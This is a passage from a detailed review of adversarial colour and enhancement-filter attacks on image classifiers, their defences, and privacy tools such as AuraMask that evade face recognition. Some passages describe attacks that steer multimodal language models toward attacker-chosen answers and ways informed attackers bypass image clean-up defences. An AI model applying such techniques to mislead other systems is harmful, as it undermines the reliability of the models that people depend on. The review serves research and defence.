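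| Borrowed colours without gradient tuning or repeats | about 27 points |
| Full method | about 41 points |

The borrowed colours alone achieve about two thirds of the full effect. The program still picks the mixture of colours that comes closest to fooling the source classifier, so this version isn't a plain filter, and a random mixture would be a cleaner baseline. Even so, the gradient contributes much less to transfer than the freedom to make large colour changes.

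That freedom has a cost, since Natural Color Fool's pictures got the lowest ratings of the six attacks in Fazlija and colleagues' human study.

### Transformers and multimodal models

The vision transformers differ as much from each other as from the older networks in how easily the edits fool them. ColorFool's images changed many more labels on ViT-S than on ResNet50. On DeiT-S, the most accurate of the three transformers on unedited photographs, ColorFool and ACE raised the error rate by only about 3 points, while Natural Color Fool raised it by 27.

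A classifier's error rate on ordinary photographs is an imperfect guide to how easily a recoloured picture will fool it. Among the classifiers without added defences, Inception-v3 made the most mistakes on the unedited photographs, at 19.2%. Yet the images Natural Color Fool made to fool ResNet18 also fooled Inception-v3 48.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the more accurate ResNet50.

These transformer results date from 2022 and cover colour attacks. Yuan and colleagues did not include EdgeFool or FilterFool in the comparison, so their results do not show whether adversarial sharpening transfers to a transformer better than plain sharpening does.

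There is even less evidence for models that connect pictures with language. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* reports that cAdv could change single words in an image-captioning network's output, such as replacing "stop sign" with "cat sitting". But the attack had direct access to that network, which was an early captioning model, not a general assistant.

Newer research concentrates on other kinds of attack. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) builds one noise pattern on a changing selection of CLIP models, which are trained to match pictures with text, so that the pattern works across models, datasets and tasks. *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks* (2025) uses a diffusion model to hide a target meaning in a picture, and reports that multimodal language models then give the response the attacker wants. The hidden signal covers all spatial frequencies,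 so it partly resembles a smooth colour edit, but it does not imitate a photo filter.

Multimodal assistants often process images through an encoder such as CLIP, and Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, notes that this gives attackers a new way to target them. An edit that misleads a widely used encoder could in principle affect several assistants at once. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no tests of adversarial enhancement filters or colour attacks on CLIP or multimodal assistants, and no new ones on vision transformers. It also found no measurements of how often a plain sharpening or gamma filter changes these models' answers, which researchers would need before attributing any errors to an attack.

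## Detection, image clean-up and retraining as defences

A photo service can defend itself by checking or cleaning each picture before relying on the classifier's label, or by changing the classifier. Most tests of these defences used images with faint noise added. Results for enhancement filters are more mixed than the papers that introduced them suggest.

### Comparing two predictions

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a detector that runs the classifier twice, once on the picture as it arrives and once on a "squeezed" copy with some information removed. One way to squeeze is to reduce the bit depth. An 8-bit colour channel has 256 levels, and a 4-bit one has 16. Another is to smooth the picture, usually with a median filter. The detector then adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

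score = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the probability of label i for the original upload and qᵢ is its probability for the squeezed copy. The score is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if no label has a nonzero probability in both. If the detector uses several squeezers, it keeps the highest score.

The operator sets the threshold on ordinary photographs alone, at the level that no more than 5% of them exceed. In the ImageNet tests by Xu and colleagues, this level was about 1.15 for a 2×2 median filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoothing changes the prediction for an altered eagle photograph:

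| | Kite, before and after | Eagle, before and after | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident mistake | 90% → 10% | 5% → 85% | 1.6 | yes |
| Narrow mistake | 60% → 20% | 30% → 70% | 0.8 | no |

In both cases smoothing restores the correct label, but only the confident mistake sets off the alarm.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a service that receives few attacks. If 10 of 1,000 uploads are adversarial and the detector catches 32% of them (its rate for EdgeFool in the next table), it would flag about 3 adversarial pictures and 50 non-adversarial ones.

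### How often the detector catches EdgeFool

Shamsabadi and colleagues ran feature squeezing on EdgeFool and six earlier attacks, with the threshold again set at 5% false alarms. These are the detection rates for ImageNet pictures made to fool ResNet50:

| Attack | 2×2 median | 3×3 median | 4-bit colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 92% | 99% |
| Private FGSM | 95% | 98% | 45% |
| DeepFool | 62% | 55% | 48% |
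| SparseFool | 42% | 9% | 13% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 40% | 31% | 24% |
| EdgeFool | 32% | 13% | 4% |
| SemanticAdv | 14% | 9% | 11% |

(Private FGSM takes repeated small steps towards a label that the classifier considers unlikely.)

With 4-bit colour, the detector flags EdgeFool's pictures no more often than unedited photographs. The 2×2 median filter does better because it removes some of the detail that EdgeFool adds. Suppose a wall has a fine checkerboard texture with pixel values of 100 and 104, which sharpening changes to 90 and 114. Every 2×2 window then contains two pixels of each value. If the filter takes the mean of the two middle values, every pixel becomes 102 and the texture disappears. A wrinkle five pixels wide fills whole windows, so most of it survives. A median filter removes almost none of SemanticAdv's colour shift because the shift is uniform.

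The 3×3 filter removes more detail than the 2×2 filter but detects fewer of EdgeFool's images, probably because stronger smoothing also alters ordinary photographs, so the threshold has to be higher. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the threshold was 1.15 for the 2×2 filter and 1.66 for the 3×3 filter.

Carlini-Wagner is easy to detect, so comparison with its 99% detection rate overstates how hard EdgeFool is to detect. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains that the attack's minimal changes leave little for a filter to undo. The detection rate also depends on the photographs. On the private scenes, the 2×2 filter caught 48% of the Carlini-Wagner pictures and 28% of EdgeFool's. On ImageNet, EdgeFool's detection rate is only 8 points lower than that of untargeted FGSM.

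The comparison also lacks a detection rate for ordinary sharpening. A median filter removes the detail that sharpening adds, so it may also change the classifier's prediction for photographs sharpened without an attack. Some of the 32% may therefore be due to sharpening alone, and a service that used this detector might flag many customers who had only sharpened their pictures.

### What survives clean-up

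Instead of raising an alarm, a service can squeeze every picture and use the new label. For the FilterFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues measured how many adversarial pictures still had a changed label on ResNet50 after three kinds of clean-up:

| Attack | No clean-up | 3-bit colour | 3×3 median | JPEG, quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 37.1% | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| SparseFool | 99.0% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 36.3% |
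| BIM | 100% | 52.7% | 46.5% | 38.1% |
| FGSM, aimed at the least likely label | 85.0% | 79.0% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| EdgeFool | 98.1% | 56.0% | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| FilterFool, log transformation | 100% | 41.3% | 42.8% | 35.7% |
| FilterFool, gamma correction (γ = 0.5) | 99.9% | 45.4% | 49.7% | 45.7% |
| FilterFool, linear detail enhancement (α = 1) | 100% | 51.5% | 53.7% | 39.6% |
| FilterFool, non-linear detail enhancement | 100% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 50.7% |
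| ColorFool | 91.7% | 65.4% | 62.2% | 66.4% |
| SemanticAdv | 89.0% | 70.1% | 69.7% | 67.6% |

Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that attacks based on image content are more robust than norm-bounded ones. This holds for the two colour attacks compared with BIM, DeepFool and SparseFool, but for the enhancement filters it depends on the filter and the clean-up. EdgeFool survives strong JPEG compression better than BIM, at 51.6% against 38.1%, but does slightly worse after a 3×3 median filter, at 43.3% against 46.5%. In all three tests, the log filter does worse than BIM, and every enhancement filter does worse than FGSM aimed at the least likely label, another norm-bounded attack.

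Part of each figure comes from the clean-up itself. DeepFool's changes are so small that strong compression should erase most of them, so its 34.8% is a rough upper limit on the errors that compression alone causes. The log filter's figure is only one point higher, so little of its attack may have survived. EdgeFool's is 17 points higher. However, plain sharpening followed by compression would also cause errors, and the paper gives no figures for this.

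Mild clean-up produces a different ranking. JPEG at quality 100, the gentlest setting, reduces EdgeFool's success rate to 69.1% and ColorFool's to 61.4%, but FilterFool's non-linear sharpener still has a rate of 99.0%. EdgeFool and ColorFool can stop soon after the label changes, which may leave many of their pictures so close to the boundary that a slight disturbance can restore the old label. FilterFool's semantic loss probably gives the new label a wider lead over the original, and Shamsabadi and colleagues found that it made the pictures more robust than the margin loss did. This wider lead seems to help against mild clean-up, but strong clean-up can remove the change that created it. By quality 25, the non-linear sharpener no longer has a higher success rate than EdgeFool.

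Reducing the colour to 4 bits lowers EdgeFool's success rate from 98.1% to 64.0%, but the detector flags only 4% of its images at the same bit depth. This may be because the wrong label leads the correct one only narrowly, so the label can change back without the probabilities changing enough for the detector to flag the image.

The results also depend on the classifier. After a 3×3 median filter, 91.5% of the gamma-corrected pictures still had a changed label on AlexNet, compared with 49.7% on ResNet50.

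Clean-up can make a classifier less accurate on images that have not been attacked. On CIFAR-10, a 2×2 median filter reduced accuracy on such images from 94.8% to 89.3%. Xu and colleagues did not consider reducing colour depth a sufficient defence by itself.

### Why one-bit pictures seem to help every attack

As the bit depth falls from 7 to 3, most attacks succeed less often. At 1 bit, they all appear to become more successful again, with 92.5% to 95.8% of labels changed on ResNet50. For DeepFool, the share is 36.2% at 7 bits and 93.7% at 1 bit.

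Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the rise in the attacks' success rate to the poor quality of the pictures. With 1 bit per channel, each red, green and blue value becomes either 0 or 255, so a picture can contain only eight colours. The tan pixel from the earlier examples (200, 120, 60) turns pure red, a grey wall of value 102 turns black and a door of value 220 turns white. The classifier mislabels most of these pictures whether or not anyone attacked them, and every changed label counts as a success, so the higher rate does not mean that the attacks have become stronger.

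Xu and colleagues set their detector's threshold at 1.994 out of 2 to keep false alarms at 5% on ImageNet pictures reduced to one-bit colour. The threshold had to be this high because squeezing almost completely changed the predictions for some ordinary photographs. At that setting, the detector caught only 8.3% of successful attacks. But one-bit colour works on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are already nearly black and white. It reduced accuracy on ordinary MNIST images only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

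### Retraining against small changes

Adversarial training adds adversarial images with their correct labels to the training data. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested images made to fool an ordinary ResNet50 on one retrained with adversarial images from the BIM attack. All the attacks succeeded less often on the retrained model. Success rates for DeepFool and the FGSM variants fell below 20%, while those for ColorFool, SemanticAdv and FilterFool's gamma correction stayed above 50%.

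Training of this kind teaches the classifier to keep its label when each pixel value changes by no more than a small limit. With a limit of 8 levels, the training covers green values from 112 to 128 for the tan pixel. Gamma correction at γ = 0.5 moves green to 56, which is 64 levels below its original value. The training examples include no change this large, so any resistance to such an edit is a side effect.

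The gamma correction result has no baseline for images given a plain filter. The retrained classifier might mislabel many darkened photographs even without an attack, so the figure of over 50% doesn't show how much of the adversarial change survived.

Side effects can still be large. For *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced ReColorAdv, the researchers trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on different kinds of attack and then attacked each one directly. These are the shares of pictures that each classifier still labelled correctly:

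| Training | No attack | ReColorAdv | Changes of up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| On ReColorAdv pictures | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| On small changes | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% |
| On both changes combined | 88.5% | 19.5% | 7.5% |

Training the classifier on pictures with small pixel changes protected it against recolouring slightly better than training on recoloured pictures did, but reduced its accuracy on ordinary pictures more. Training on recoloured pictures gave little protection against small pixel changes. The paper suggests that some protection carries over because both attacks change pixel values without moving anything in the picture.

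However, ReColorAdv limits how far each colour can move. The limit in its red, green and blue version is about 25 levels, compared with the 64-level shift in the gamma example. Protection against larger edits can be uneven. In Fazlija and colleagues' human study, SemanticAdv seldom fooled the defended ResNet-50, but Natural Color Fool usually did.

Converting every picture to greyscale did not stop the colour attack ReColorAdv. An ordinarily trained greyscale classifier labelled only 4.1% of the attacked pictures correctly, because ReColorAdv can still change the brightness of each colour. Using greyscale also lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by about four points.

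### Training on Instagram presets

A classifier that handles ordinary photo filters would be useful even without attackers, because people filter photos for their own reasons. In *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied 20 Instagram presets to every ImageNet photograph to create ImageNet-Instagram. An ordinary ResNet50 labelled 76.1% of the unfiltered photographs correctly and 67.2% of the filtered ones. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points with the Toaster preset and by 21 with Gotham, which discards colour. Even 1977, which changes colours only slightly, lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

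Wu and colleagues also compared the classifier's internal feature maps before and after filtering. Presets that shifted these maps further tended to cause more errors, so the researchers built a small module meant to reverse the shift inside the network.

A separate pretrained network examines the picture, and the module uses its output to choose a scale and a shift for each channel of a feature map. The module normalises the channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, applies the scale and shift, and adds the result to the values the channel had before normalising. Suppose a channel has the values 2, 4 and 6 for an unfiltered photograph, and a preset changes them to 5, 6 and 7. Normalising 5, 6 and 7 gives about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A scale of 0.82 and a shift of −2 turn these into about −3, −2 and −1, and adding them to 5, 6 and 7 restores 2, 4 and 6. If the scale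 and shift are both zero, the channel's values don't change.

Real presets can change feature maps in ways that no scale and shift can undo, so the correction is only partial. The researchers compared it with fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights of the whole classifier, using a small sample of filtered photographs. In a second experiment, they trained on half of the ImageNet labels and tested on the other half:

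| ResNet50 | All labels in training | Labels absent from filtered training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| With the correction module | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Fine-tuning works slightly better when the filtered sample includes every label, but it worsens the classifier's performance on labels missing from the sample. The module seems to learn about the presets rather than the objects. Fine-tuning on the full filtered collection, 200 times as large as the sample, raised accuracy to 74.5%.

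Removing the preset from the picture itself was much less successful. When the researchers used a style-transfer network to make the photographs look unfiltered, ResNet50's accuracy fell to 35.5%, possibly because the style transfer added flaws.

These experiments used fixed presets and had no attacker. Better accuracy on images filtered with Toaster or Gotham would lower the error rate for plain filters. That might also reduce transfer, since plain filters seem to account for much of it, but it would not necessarily stop an attacker who adjusts a filter until the label changes.

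### Rebuilding the picture

Newer defences use diffusion models to clean a picture. DiffPure, the standard example, adds random noise to the picture and lets the model remove it, in the hope that the adversarial change disappears too. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) found that adding more noise made the defence more robust but reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

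Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, designed a defence that is also meant to work against unrestricted attacks. It first replaces each pixel with the average of its 14 neighbours in a 3×5 window, which blurs away fine detail. A diffusion model trained to sharpen low-quality pictures then fills in plausible new detail. Cleaning an ImageNet picture takes about 1.1 seconds, compared with 13 to 146 seconds for earlier diffusion defences.

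The unrestricted attacks in Dai and colleagues' tests use diffusion models, not photo filters. Against AdvDiff, which generates adversarial pictures from scratch, ResNet50's accuracy was 42.2% with their defence and at most 26.7% with earlier defences. Against DiffAttack, which alters a real photograph, its accuracy was 65.5% with their defence and at most 62.3% with earlier ones. But their defence also had higher accuracy on clean photographs, at 75.3% compared with 69.5% for the earlier defence that did best against DiffAttack. This 5.8-point difference is larger than the 3.2-point lead under DiffAttack, so that lead may reflect better general accuracy rather than better resistance.

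The design should work better against added detail than against changes in tone or colour. Averaging flattens the sharpened checkerboard much as a median filter does. But if gamma correction has darkened a flat grey wall from 102 to 41, the average of the neighbouring pixels is still 41, and nothing obvious would make the sharpening model brighten it.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows that a service smooths its uploads can include the smoothing in the attack. With EdgeFool, the attacker would pass each finished picture through the median filter before the source classifier labels it, so that the network learns changes that survive the filter. If a step such as JPEG's rounding blocks the gradient, the attacker can compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of that step. ColorFool needs no gradient and could keep sampling colours until the picture fools the classifier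 both before and after clean-up.

Few of the tests allowed for this:

| Defence | Attack in the test | Did the attack allow for the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | EdgeFool and six others | no |
| Feature squeezing | Instagram presets | yes, the search penalised detected pictures |
| Bit reduction, median filter, JPEG | FilterFool and others | no |
| ResNet50 retrained on BIM pictures | FilterFool and others | no, the pictures were made for the ordinary ResNet50 |
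| Training on small changes or recolouring | ReColorAdv and others | yes |
| Feature correction for presets | none | – |
| Averaging and diffusion | norm-bounded attacks | partly |

Baia and colleagues, who developed the Instagram attack, used feature squeezing as the detector. Xu and colleagues argued that their detector makes an informed attacker's task considerably harder, but called for more research on such attackers.

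For the last row, Dai and colleagues gave the attacker gradients from the diffusion model but not from the averaging step, because their implementation blocks them. ResNet50 still labelled 66.9% of the pictures correctly. They count the blocked gradients as a strength of the defence, but averaging is a fixed weighted sum, so an attacker who knows the weights can easily work out its gradient. The 66.9% figure is therefore probably too optimistic.

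Earlier defences of this kind have failed under closer testing. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that defeated diffusion-based clean-up by computing gradients through the whole denoising process. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) notes that informed attackers have bypassed image transformations that had looked robust.

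## Enhancement filters that keep photographs from automated recognition

Many researchers in this field intend their filters to protect people who post photographs. These people want friends to enjoy their pictures, but may not want software to work out who they are or where they live. Blurring a face or a room also hides it from software, but few people want to post a blurred photograph. An adversarial enhancement filter is meant to produce an attractive photograph that software misreads.

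Ordinary edits already give some protection by accident. *The Geo-Privacy Bonus of Popular Photo Enhancements* (2017) used 8.5 million social media images to study software that estimates where someone took a photograph. Standard edits, such as filters and cropping, hid the location of up to 19% of the images that the software could otherwise have placed. The software could still place the rest, which leaves plenty of room for an adversarial filter to do better.

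### The Pixel Privacy task

In 2018, MediaEval, a series of shared research tasks on multimedia, began a competition called Pixel Privacy. According to *Pixel privacy*, the paper that introduced it, entrants had to stop a classifier from inferring sensitive information from a photograph without reducing the photograph's value to its owner. Their changes could be hard to notice or could make the photograph more appealing.

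Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019), in *Pixel Privacy 2019*, illustrate the danger with "cybercasing", in which criminals use online information to choose their victims. A burglar could run location software on someone's holiday photos to plan a break-in.

In the 2019 competition, entrants had white-box access to a ResNet50 trained on 365 kinds of scene. They developed their edits on 3,000 photographs and submitted edited versions of 600 others. The organisers measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell, and any wrong label counted as protection. If an entry protected enough photographs, a program called NIMA scored their visual appeal. A small panel of experts then examined the photographs on which the entries' scores differed most.

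Entrants combined appeal and protection in different ways. Linardos, Little and McGuinness (2019), in *MediaEval 2019*, subtracted the gradient of an aesthetics model from FGSM's gradient to steer the noise towards changes that preserve appeal. Sakha (2019), in *Image Enhancement and Adversarial Attack Pipeline for Scene Privacy Protection*, enhanced the photograph first and then added adversarial noise. The entry *First Steps in Pixel Privacy* (2018) found that style transfer could both make photographs more appealing and reduce the classifier's accuracy, although nobody had designed it for privacy.

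Liu and colleagues had doubts about their own task because a burglar can still tell that a photograph shows someone's home if an edit changes its label from "bedroom" to "closet". Users also rarely know which classifier will examine their pictures, let alone its weights.

The 2020 competition replaced the scene classifier with one that rates image quality. MediaEval's *Pixel Privacy* (2020) explains that search engines take quality into account, so a low rating would make personal photos harder for strangers to find. The organisers saved every entry as a JPEG at quality 90 before scoring it, which made the test more like what happens to photographs online.

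### Sixty private scenes

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested EdgeFool on Private-Places365, a benchmark made from the scene photographs. *Scene Privacy Protection*, by Li, Shamsabadi and colleagues, lists the benchmark's 60 labels. Some places are sensitive in themselves, such as bedrooms, hospital rooms, churches and army bases. Others reveal something about a person's life, such as airport terminals, bars, classrooms and beaches. The list includes both "bedroom" and "closet", so an edit that swaps them replaces one private label with another.

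In Li and colleagues' tests, ResNet50 labelled only 56.4% of the 3,000 unedited photographs correctly. For the other 43.6%, a filter could change the wrong label to the correct one, which would expose the scene. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues limited their 2019 test set to photographs that the classifier labelled correctly.

Protection also has to be hard to reverse. Li and colleagues found that FGSM aimed at the least likely label changed "aqueduct" to "operating room" 38% of the time. Someone who knows this pattern could guess the original label. Their attack, private FGSM, ranks the labels by probability, skips the top ones that together account for 99%, and picks a target at random from the rest. No original label then led to any one target more than 6% of the time. ResNet50 never ranked the correct label first, and ranked it in the top five for 5.6% of the photographs.

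Enhancement filters that use the margin loss may be easier to reverse, because that loss favours whichever wrong label is already close. The repeated version of FGSM that Li and colleagues tested works similarly and changed "bus interior" to "train interior" 38% of the time.

### Why faces are different

A face recogniser has to handle people who were not in its training data, so it cannot choose from a fixed list of labels. It turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares embeddings by their cosine distance:

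distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the embeddings a and b. If the distance is below a threshold τ, the recogniser treats the two faces as the same person. With invented two-number embeddings, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96 and a distance of 0.04, so they match at τ = 0.6. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their distance is 1 and they do not match. A protective filter has to raise the distance to at least τ, but it doesn't have to make the face resemble any other particular person.

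Viewers are also harder to satisfy when the image shows a face. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* that human vision seems to devote specialised neural resources to faces. A slight change to the nose can make a portrait look like someone else, while a slight change to the texture of a wall may go unnoticed.

### How AuraMask trains a filter

*AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to imitate Instagram presets while disrupting face recognition. Like FilterFool, it imitates a chosen filter, but it trains one network per preset instead of one per photograph. The trained network filters a new photograph in one to three seconds without access to any recogniser, while older protection tools can take up to 15 minutes.

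During training, an open-source library creates the target picture for each face by applying the plain preset. The network then learns to lower the sum of an aesthetic loss and an adversarial loss.

The aesthetic loss compares the network's output with the target. Half of it comes from the similarity score TOPIQ. TOPIQ is itself a neural network, so adversarial training can corrupt its scores. The researchers therefore made the other half a fixed formula, either squared error or SSIM depending on the filter.

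The adversarial loss compares the filtered face with the original. Earlier attacks simply minimised the cosine similarity S, which can push it all the way to −1 and distort the picture more than necessary. Lagogiannis and colleagues minimise

|S| − τ

The absolute value is lowest at S = 0, where the embeddings are at right angles, so the loss doesn't push them further apart. The paper also says that subtracting τ targets the loss at the recogniser's threshold, and that a negative loss means the filter works. The printed formula supports neither claim. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, so training would be the same without it. With τ = 0.6, a similarity of 0.5 gives a loss of −0.1, but the distance is also 0.5, which is below the threshold and therefore still a match.

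The training faces came from Flickr Diverse Faces, a collection of 1.5 million faces. The researchers kept the larger images, which gave them 217,000 for training and 24,000 for validation. Each network processed 1.6 million images, about seven passes through the training set.

They made a single-target and an ensemble version of each of 40 presets, 80 filters in all. They trained the single-target versions against one recogniser, ArcFace, and the ensemble versions against both ArcFace and VGGFace2. Training did not include a third recogniser, Facenet.

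### How often the filters prevent a match

Lagogiannis and colleagues compared the filters with Fawkes and LowKey, two older tools designed to hide their changes. The first test compared each filtered photograph with its original. The second compared two different photographs of the same person, one of them filtered, using 1,100 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set. The table shows how often the recogniser still found a match, so lower figures mean better protection. For AuraMask, it gives the range across the 40 presets.

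| Photographs compared | Filter | ArcFace | VGGFace2 | Facenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| Same | Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| Same | AuraMask, single-target | 0.1–6.6% | 99.4–100% | 76.3–99.7% |
| Same | AuraMask, ensemble | 0.9–13.9% | 5.3–24.3% | 7.3–61.3% |
| Different | LowKey | 12.2% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Different | Fawkes, strongest setting | 56.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |
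| Different | AuraMask, single-target | 0.5–2.5% | 68.6–81.3% | 60.5–85.3% |
| Different | AuraMask, ensemble | 4.7–23.0% | 1.5–9.0% | 6.6–54.4% |

(The last single-target range leaves out a 0% for the Dogpatch preset, which is probably a misprint.)

The single-target filters nearly always defeat ArcFace but barely affect VGGFace2, which matched 79.8% of the different-photograph pairs with no filter. The paper does not include a comparison with the plain presets, but their colour changes alone probably give little protection, because the single-target filters make similar changes and VGGFace2 still recognises almost everyone. If so, most of the ensemble filters' effect must come from the adversarial changes, unlike the transfer of adversarial sharpening to other object classifiers.

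The ensemble filters protect well against the two recognisers used in their training. Facenet better indicates how they would perform against an unknown recogniser, and they protect less well against it. On different photographs, Facenet matched about 22% of the pairs with the median ensemble filter. LowKey did better than all 40 ensemble filters on this test, and Fawkes at its strongest setting did better than 35 of them. The paper's claim that the ensemble filters outperform Fawkes on every recogniser therefore doesn't hold on this test.

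The paper names Moon, a black-and-white preset, as the strongest ensemble filter, with an average reduction of 93.9% in same-photograph matches. The full results in the appendix list that figure under Maven and give 86.6% for Moon, so one of the two tables must be mislabeled.

### What people thought of the filters

Lagogiannis and colleagues surveyed 630 people on Prolific, in two rounds of 315. Each person saw one photograph next to an edited version and rated their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. Some of the statements were about whether the filter made them look less human, whether family or friends would ask about it, and whether they would avoid sharing the picture.

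The researchers assigned each person to one of seven conditions: no edit, Fawkes, LowKey or one of four AuraMask filters. That gives about 45 people per condition in each round. The first round used random photographs, some of them blurry or dark, and the second used five clear, well-lit faces. The table shows which older tools each filter beat by a statistically significant margin:

| AuraMask filter | First round | Second round |
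|---|---|---|
| Moon | Fawkes and LowKey | Fawkes and LowKey |
| Nashville | Fawkes and LowKey | Fawkes |
| Sutro | Fawkes and LowKey | Fawkes |
| Dogpatch | neither | Fawkes |

Moon changed the photograph the most, according to automatic similarity scores, but people found it the most acceptable of the edits. LowKey stayed closest to the original and was among the least acceptable. People seem to mind an obvious, familiar effect less than a small, strange one.

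In a second task, participants compared versions made with 12 AuraMask filters, Fawkes and LowKey, and chose up to three they would use on their own photos. Moon was the most popular, followed by Amaro and Sutro. Participants chose most AuraMask filters more often than either older tool, but 1977 and Sierra ranked near the bottom.

All the AuraMask pictures in the study came from single-target filters. Lagogiannis and colleagues left out the ensemble versions because these can alter the nose or add ghostly features around the person. The filters that participants approved of therefore hardly affect VGGFace2 or Facenet, and nobody rated the filters with broader protection. The study also had no plain presets for comparison, so Moon's high score may partly reflect a liking for black-and-white portraits. Participants rated strangers' faces, and they might be less forgiving of changes to their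 own.

### How long the protection lasts

A filter's protection has to survive whatever a website or a recogniser's operator does to the posted photograph. AuraMask's training applied blur, noise and sharpening only to photographs before they were filtered, and the published tests do not compress the output. JPEG compression affected some filters for object classifiers much more than others. For faces, the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) reports that JPEG compression, face-restoration software and diffusion-based clean-up all weaken protective changes to pixels. AuraMask's colours would probably survive compression, but its protection seems to depend on less visible changes.

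An operator could also filter the reference photograph. When both pictures had the same ensemble version of Dogpatch, ArcFace matched 94% of the pairs, slightly more than the 90.5% it matched without any filter. Lagogiannis and colleagues reply that users can choose from many filters, which are unlikely to move a face to the same place among the embeddings. Their own results are mixed:

| Ensemble filters on the two photographs | ArcFace | VGGFace2 | Facenet |
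|---|---|---|---|
| Dogpatch and Nashville | 93% | 78% | 57% |
| Dogpatch and Moon | 90% | 84% | 50% |
| Moon and Nashville | 88% | 79% | 44% |
| Sutro and Nashville | 9% | 16% | 12% |
| Dogpatch and Sutro | 6% | 11% | 10% |
| Moon and Sutro | 2% | 9% | 7% |

Only the combinations with Sutro protect well. Because the trained filters are public, an operator could apply all 80 to one reference photograph and search with each result. Lagogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that the security of mixing filters still needs testing.

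Future recognisers are a more basic problem. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) points out that users alter a photograph once, before posting it, but the alteration has to fool every later model. An operator can save the pictures and wait for a better recogniser, and users cannot protect those saved copies by improving their filter. AuraMask's tests provide little evidence on this, since the unseen recogniser, Facenet, dates from 2015 and is older than the two used in training.

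Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. After tests with common image noise and commercial recognition services, they call this kind of protection "a false sense of privacy". They propose replacing the face's identity with a new one while keeping enough of its appearance for friends to recognise the person. This method doesn't rely on a flaw that a recogniser's developers can fix, but the photograph is no longer an exact likeness.

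The clearest recent measurement of what a new model can do comes from a related problem, stopping image generators from learning a person's face. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) protected photographs using the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, then tested them on two later versions. Lower scores mean better protection:

| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | SDXL |
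|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| PhotoGuard, a protection tool | 0.172 | 0.191 | 0.687 |

PhotoGuard still worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1 but gave no benefit on SDXL, which replaced the main parts of the model together. This example shows that a single upgrade can remove the protection, though a face recogniser may behave differently.

Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that their filters cannot guarantee protection. They describe the filters as tools of resistance for people with far less power than governments and companies. They argue that such tools can still be worthwhile because they can make automatic matching less likely, slow analysts down by forcing them to look more closely, let users say that they simply like the filter, and serve as visible protest. They add that users need clear information about the risks.

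Some of these arguments depend more on the evidence than others. A protest can succeed even if the filter fails to prevent recognition. People can plausibly say they just like the filter when they use the single-target versions, but less plausibly when the picture has an altered nose. The value of delaying recognition depends on how much time the filter gains, which Lagogiannis and colleagues did not measure.

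Classifiers with 365 labels are no longer the only threat to private places. Vision-language models can work out a location from small clues, and *Adversarial Attacks for Good* warns that they can do so even when face recognition fails. *GeoShield* (2025) adds faint noise to disrupt this inference and reports that, against models it had no access to, it protects photographs better than earlier attacks did. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) makes its changes with a diffusion model and tests them on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its photographs were still much better protected than unaltered ones after clean-up with DiffPure. *Not Where You Think* (2026) warns that noise fitted to one model may quickly become outdated. It favours changing the visible clues themselves, because a newer model would also see those changes.
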